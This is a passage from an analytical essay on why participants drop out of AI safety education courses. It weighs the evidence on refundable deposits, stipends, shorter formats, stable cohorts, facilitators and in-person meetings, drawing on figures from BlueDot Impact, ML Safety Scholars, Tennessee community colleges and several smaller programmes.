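Even a $500 fee can fail to keep people in a course. *The empty seats are worth $40,000*, by natashaleewj, gives one participant's count from a three-week course at that price, with daily tasks that could take as little as ten minutes. Of the 151 people who bought the course on its own, 77 (51%) did the first day's task, 47 (31%) did the last day's and 30 did all 21. People who got the course as part of a bundle were more likely to do the first task (75%) and about as likely to do the last (28%). This is an anecdote about a course that its author thought was poor, but about half of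 the people who paid $500 didn't do even the first task.

A refundable deposit is different, because participants get the money back only if they keep attending. Gergely and Kōshin announced one for a six-week course in the mathematics of AI alignment that began in March 2025. Participants paid $200 and would get back $25 for each week they attended and the last $50 for completing the course. Someone who left after three weeks would lose $125. A grant from ARIA, a British research funding agency, made the refunds possible, but a deposit still excludes anyone who can't spare $200 for six weeks. No completion figures appear to be public, and even a high completion rate wouldn't show that the deposit was responsible, because the course also required applicants to submit solutions to mathematics problems.

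A stipend gives people a similar reason to stay without requiring them to pay first. Machine Learning Safety Scholars paid students $4,500 for nine weeks, or $4,000 if they skipped the final project, and the organisers checked that students had done their assignments before paying them. The programme admitted just over 100 of more than 450 applicants. Of the 104 who graduated or dropped out, 61% graduated. That is lower than the 67% who attended the last learning session of BlueDot's June 2024 alignment course, but Machine Learning Safety Scholars required six to eight times as many hours a week.

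Only 47% of graduates reported spending more than 30 hours a week, so the students who had thought the advertised 30 to 40 hours was exaggerated were partly right.

The stipend's clearest effect was on who could take part, since most graduates said they wouldn't have done the course without it. But five graduates said the money was their main motive, and at least two students seem to have enrolled intending to plagiarize every assignment. Woodside suspected 19 students of plagiarism in all and thought the stipend had probably increased plagiarism, but still thought paying it was worthwhile.

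At the same rate, roughly $14 an hour, a stipend for a 25-hour course would be about $360 per participant. BlueDot put the cost of its 15-hour governance course at about £600 per participant in early 2025, so stipends would add substantially to costs. If the stipend depended on attendance, participants in a discussion course could also easily collect it by joining the video call and doing something else.

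## Do shorter courses, stable groups and better facilitators keep people in?

Shortening a course probably reduces dropout, but the evidence comes mostly from colleges, because BlueDot hasn't published completion rates for its five-day or five-week courses. More people finished projects after BlueDot stopped reshuffling cohorts in June 2024, though it changed several other things at the same time. There is almost no evidence on whether better facilitators keep people in.

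### The extra week in June 2024

BlueDot Impact thinks the eighth session it added in June 2024 probably lowered attendance at the end of the learning phase. But the extra week probably explains only part of the four- or seven-point fall. In March, attendance dropped by one point between the sixth and seventh sessions, and by an average of 2.7 points per session over the whole learning phase, so an eighth session should have lowered attendance by one to three points. The new session would have had to be unusually off-putting to lower it more, but participants gave each of its readings an average rating above 4 out of 5.

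Comparing the seventh session of each course would be fairer, but BlueDot published June attendance only for the eighth. According to BlueDot Impact, the June course also dropped a preparatory week on machine learning and moved its main content into week 1, which pushed some of that week's material into week 2. It also ran through the summer holidays. Any of these differences could have shifted attendance by a few points.

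Small weekly losses do add up, though. If a five-week course began with 93% attendance and lost people at the same weekly rate as March's learning phase, about 82% would attend the fifth session, compared with 39% at March's last project session. A high completion rate for AGI Strategy would therefore partly reflect the course's short length.

### Five days or five weeks

In its review of 2023, BlueDot Impact said all its courses took about five hours a week for two or three months. It offered only part-time study because it expected the most ambitious and skilled people to be in demanding jobs already.

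By early 2025, BlueDot Impact was also running courses over five consecutive days, including an introductory one with 20 places per round. Its five-day governance course had two hours of independent study and a 90-minute discussion each day, and it told applicants they could take the course alongside full-time work. It put the total at around 15 hours, but the daily schedule adds up to 17.5.

The intensive format of AGI Strategy takes five hours a day, and BlueDot Impact now says it is for people "who can clear a week". Few people could add five hours to a normal working day, so this format suits fewer people than the 2025 version did. The part-time format takes five hours a week, as in 2023, but lasts only five weeks.

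Compressing a course gives participants less time to lose interest or have their circumstances change. If 3% of participants left each week because of a family crisis, a new job or some other event, a five-week course would lose about 14% of its participants this way, and a five-day course only 3%.

However, a minor problem is more disruptive in a five-day course than in a weekly one. Someone with flu for three days would usually miss at most one weekly discussion. In a five-day course, they would miss three of the five discussions and fall nine hours behind on the preparation, with no free days to catch up. A five-day course might therefore lose fewer people gradually but more people who miss a day or two and give up.

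If BlueDot did publish completion rates by format, a higher rate for the intensive one might only reflect who chose it. Suppose 85% of people with plenty of free time finish whichever format they take, and 60% of busy people do. If people with free time make up 80% of the intensive groups and 30% of the part-time ones, the completion rates would be 80% and about 68%, even though the format had no effect on whether anyone finished.

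A short enough course might suit busy people too. In spring 2025, EA Finland ran a weekend introduction to effective altruism for 20 people, aimed at those who find it hard to commit to five weekly sessions. According to its *Organizing EA crash courses*, the organisers found the weekend more accessible than their usual five-week programme. But its six one-hour workshops took only about a quarter of the time AGI Strategy takes.

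### Evidence from colleges

The best evidence on course length comes from Tennessee's 13 public community colleges, which teach many of the same courses over either 14 to 16 weeks or six to eight. *Fast Track to Success?* (Matheny, Dell and colleagues, 2025) analysed about three million course enrolments from 2015 to 2023. It compared the same students' results in short and long courses, because better students might prefer one length. The withdrawal rate was 6.5% in the long courses and about half that in the short ones, a drop of 3.2 percentage points. A second method, based on how many short sections each college had offered a year earlier, gave a similar drop of 3.7 points.

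Students' choice of course length probably didn't distort these results much. Many of the students Matheny and colleagues interviewed hadn't noticed they had signed up for a short course until it began. BlueDot's applicants know which format they are choosing, so a simple comparison of its two formats would be much less reliable.

The halving of withdrawals probably overstates the benefit for a free course, because people on free courses can stop coming without formally withdrawing. A college student who did that would usually fail, and failures fell by less, from 15.9% to about 14%. The combined share of students who withdrew or failed fell by roughly a fifth, from about 22% to 17.5%. Some of that drop may be due to easier marking, since instructors admitted to grading short courses more leniently.

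The withdrawal figures also leave out anyone who left in the first two weeks of term. If the same cut-off applied to the short courses, it would exclude departures during the first 29% of a seven-week course but only the first 13% of a 15-week one. Short courses would then appear to lose fewer people than they did.

It's also unclear how well the result carries over to BlueDot. Students on short courses often take two or three at once instead of four or five, so they can concentrate on each one. A BlueDot participant with a full-time job has the same job whichever format they choose, unless they take the week off. *Fast, Flexible Paths for Students*, a research brief from the University of California, Davis, reports that students generally did better in shortened courses, but that online students in California and Virginia did worse in them than in full-length online courses. That may matter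 for BlueDot, whose courses are all online, although the finding is about course performance rather than dropout.

Research on intensive teaching rarely covers anything as short as five days. *Assessment Literacy and Feedback Design in Intensive Block Teaching* (Wallace and Ellingworth, 2026) reviews work on blocks of two to six weeks, but it covers assessment rather than dropout. *Narrowing student retention gaps through immersive block learning* (Roche, Wilson and Goode, 2026) examines retention over six years at an Australian university. But the university had introduced block scheduling as part of a wider curriculum reform, so any change is hard to attribute to the schedule alone. The Tennessee results are therefore better evidence about BlueDot's move from twelve weeks to five than about the choice between five weeks and five days.

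### A bootcamp that lost one person

A longer and much harder course can still keep nearly everyone. The Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp consisted of five weeks of remote study, mostly programming, and a week of projects in Finland. According to *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp*, its two organisers aimed to lose no more than 33% of participants, a rate that people familiar with similar programmes had called respectable. They lost 8% of 12 participants, which must have been one person, so a second dropout would have doubled the rate.

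The organisers had made 13 offers to about 80 applicants, after half-hour interviews and an hour-long coding test, and favoured people willing to pay for their own flights to Finland. They also let about half the group study part-time. Vili, one of the organisers, worked with each part-time participant to choose a reduced set of materials. He had doubted that part-time study would work, but later called it "100% the right choice" because requiring full-time study would have excluded talented people.

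Vili also checked in with participants individually and cut their workload when they were struggling. Several who were very stressed relaxed noticeably after a short chat. This may have prevented some departures, but a group of 12 is too small to tell.

Attachment to the group doesn't seem to explain the result. Participants were up to 16 time zones apart, worked in pairs only a few times during the remote phase, and let the regular coffee chats lapse. The prospect of the week in Finland may have kept some of them from dropping out, but an online course can't offer that.

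### Keeping cohorts together

BlueDot reshuffled its cohorts before the March 2024 projects so that people working on similar topics could help each other. Jones quotes a facilitator whose original cohorts had bonded and who found the new ones "much less engaged" and far more likely to lose people. Participants also complained about meeting at a new time with a new group. Only 2% of survey responses mentioned the change, but people who left because of it were the least likely to reply.

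Jones decided to keep cohorts together in future. BlueDot had already done so on the governance course that began in April 2024, and an early analysis suggested that more people were continuing into the project phase. Jones gives no figures for that course.

On the June alignment course, participants stayed in the same cohort throughout unless BlueDot had to disband it. BlueDot Impact also made several other changes to the project phase:

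- a template for project proposals, to help people get started
- weekly goals and check-ins
- a template for the final write-up
- clearer requirements for participants to give each other feedback
- examples of good projects from the March course

For every 100 people at the last learning session, 75 submitted a project in June, compared with 49 in March. Attendance figures suggest that a smaller share of people left between the learning and project phases in June, and that a larger share of those who started projects finished them. In March, 54% of participants came to the first project session and 36% submitted a project, which is two submissions for every three people at that session. In June, 67% of participants came to the last learning session. Even if all of them had started projects, March's ratio would have produced submissions from only about 45% of participants. The actual figure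 was 50%, so the finishing rate probably rose.

The move into the project phase must have gone better too. If attendance had fallen by 27% at that point in June, as it did in March, only 49% of participants would have come to the first project session, so even if all of them had submitted a project, the submission rate would have been just short of 50%. Both calculations assume that few people submitted projects without attending, which isn't certain. But BlueDot Impact does report that attendance fell considerably less than in March, though it doesn't give the June figures.

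The figures don't show which change made the difference, and BlueDot Impact is itself uncertain. Stable cohorts could have improved the finish as well as the start, since people may not want to let down a group they have known for two months. The templates could also have helped at the start, if a sample project convinced nervous beginners to come to the first session. Participants said the main benefit of the project sessions was accountability, including having to set a goal for the week. June's participants had both a familiar group and a weekly goal, and either could have provided that accountability.

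The technical project sprint is now a separate course, so someone who finishes the technical course and doesn't want to do a project can just not apply. In 2024, the same person would have counted against the completion rate. BlueDot doesn't appear to have published how many people go on to the sprint.

### Switching cohorts

Participants could also choose to switch cohorts, and BlueDot received 1,052 switching requests on the March 2024 course. Staff handled 15% of them, or about 158, by hand, and software handled the rest. In early 2023, before BlueDot had this software, each switch took staff five to ten minutes. At that rate, automation saved roughly 75 to 150 hours on the March 2024 course.

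The manual requests were usually the difficult ones, because people made them when none of the sessions on offer suited them. Staff often had to choose between an overfull cohort and one at the wrong level. Later in the course, BlueDot added a warning about these difficulties and made people explain why they couldn't attend their own session or switch automatically. Manual requests then fell quite a bit. Jones accepts that some people may have skipped the session instead, and doesn't report whether absences rose, but thinks the change was still worthwhile.

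Switching between cohorts probably keeps up attendance in the short term, because someone who is busy on Tuesday can go to Thursday's discussion instead of missing a week. But it leaves a gap in the Tuesday cohort and puts a stranger in the Thursday one. If many people switch, no cohort has enough regulars to form a group people would be sorry to leave. The March participant whose cohort had shrunk to two or three regulars would have preferred four to six.

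Jones thought BlueDot had the balance about right. That seems reasonable, because occasional switching is much less disruptive than reshuffling. A participant who switches for a week can return to their usual group, while everyone in a reshuffled cohort has to get to know a new group. But BlueDot hasn't published dropout rates for frequent switchers. Even if it did, they would be hard to interpret, since the people who switch most probably also have the least predictable schedules.

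### Facilitators

BlueDot Impact's ordinary facilitators led one or two cohorts each. In 2024 BlueDot began hiring Teaching Fellows to lead five to ten. Its job advert, *Teaching Fellow, AI Alignment*, offers from £4,940 for five cohorts to £9,640 for ten over an initial 16 weeks, or about £27 to £40 an hour. According to the advert, Teaching Fellows provide "higher-quality learning experiences" than standard facilitators and are better able to help participants after the course. The advert gives no attendance data, and BlueDot doesn't appear to have published any by type of facilitator.

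Better discussions presumably make people more likely to come back. Half of the March survey responses praised the group discussions, and 20% praised the facilitators. Jones concluded from recordings and feedback that the facilitator's questions made a difference. Asking how to improve a proposal worked better than asking only what was wrong with it. A Teaching Fellow who leads the same session ten times in a week gets a lot of practice at asking such questions.

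But a Teaching Fellow with ten cohorts of six to eight participants has 60 to 80 people to look after, compared with at most 16 for an ordinary facilitator, who can more easily notice that someone has gone quiet and message them. Teaching Fellows should reduce dropout if people leave because the discussions are dull, but might increase it if people leave because they have fallen behind and nobody has checked on them.

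More recently, BlueDot has paid facilitators $250 per session for about three hours of preparation and two of discussion, according to BlueDot Impact's *Facilitator*. It pays $150 per session for each additional group because the preparation is already done. Facilitating one AGI Strategy group of eight for five sessions therefore costs $1,250, or about $156 per participant. A second group of eight with the same facilitator costs about $94 per participant.

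BlueDot also pays $250 for one-to-one mentoring equivalent to a session. The advert presents this mentoring as a way to launch careers in AI safety, so it may go mainly to the most promising participants rather than those about to drop out.

Facilitators' pay gives them a slight reason to keep people coming. BlueDot Impact still sometimes disbands or reshuffles groups because of attendance, and it adjusts facilitators' pay when it does, so a facilitator whose group loses too many people could earn less. The policy also suggests that dropout remains a problem in the shorter courses, but it doesn't show how large the problem is.

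Good facilitators aren't enough on their own. In AIS Collab Germany's winter 2023 course, participants rated their facilitators about 4.3 out of 5 and the sense of community 8.9 out of 10, yet weekly attendance fell by more than half. The people who left may have had a worse experience, but probably few of them answered the survey.

### Meeting in person

Local groups that meet in person might keep more people, but the course with the best result also took a deposit. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes this course, whose organisers chose 21 of 46 applicants and charged each participant 150 Australian dollars. Anyone who attended at least ten of the 14 sessions and did a project got back 165 dollars. Nineteen of the 21 (90%) completed the course.

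That is far higher than the 50% of BlueDot's June 2024 participants who submitted a project, even though the requirements were stricter. But participants would lose their bond if they left, and people who agree to pay a bond and travel to 14 sessions are probably more committed than the average applicant to a free online course, so it's impossible to tell how much meeting in person contributed.

AIS Collab Germany could offer a fairer comparison of online and in-person groups because it has run both in the same programme. But it had only two to four in-person groups in winter 2023 and one in summer 2024, and it doesn't report their attendance separately.

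Lens Academy's *Superintelligence risk education that scales* describes a free online course that combines group meetings with an AI tutor and accepts everyone without an application. Its first cohort had 20 students and lasted seven weeks, but Lens Academy doesn't report how many stayed to the end.
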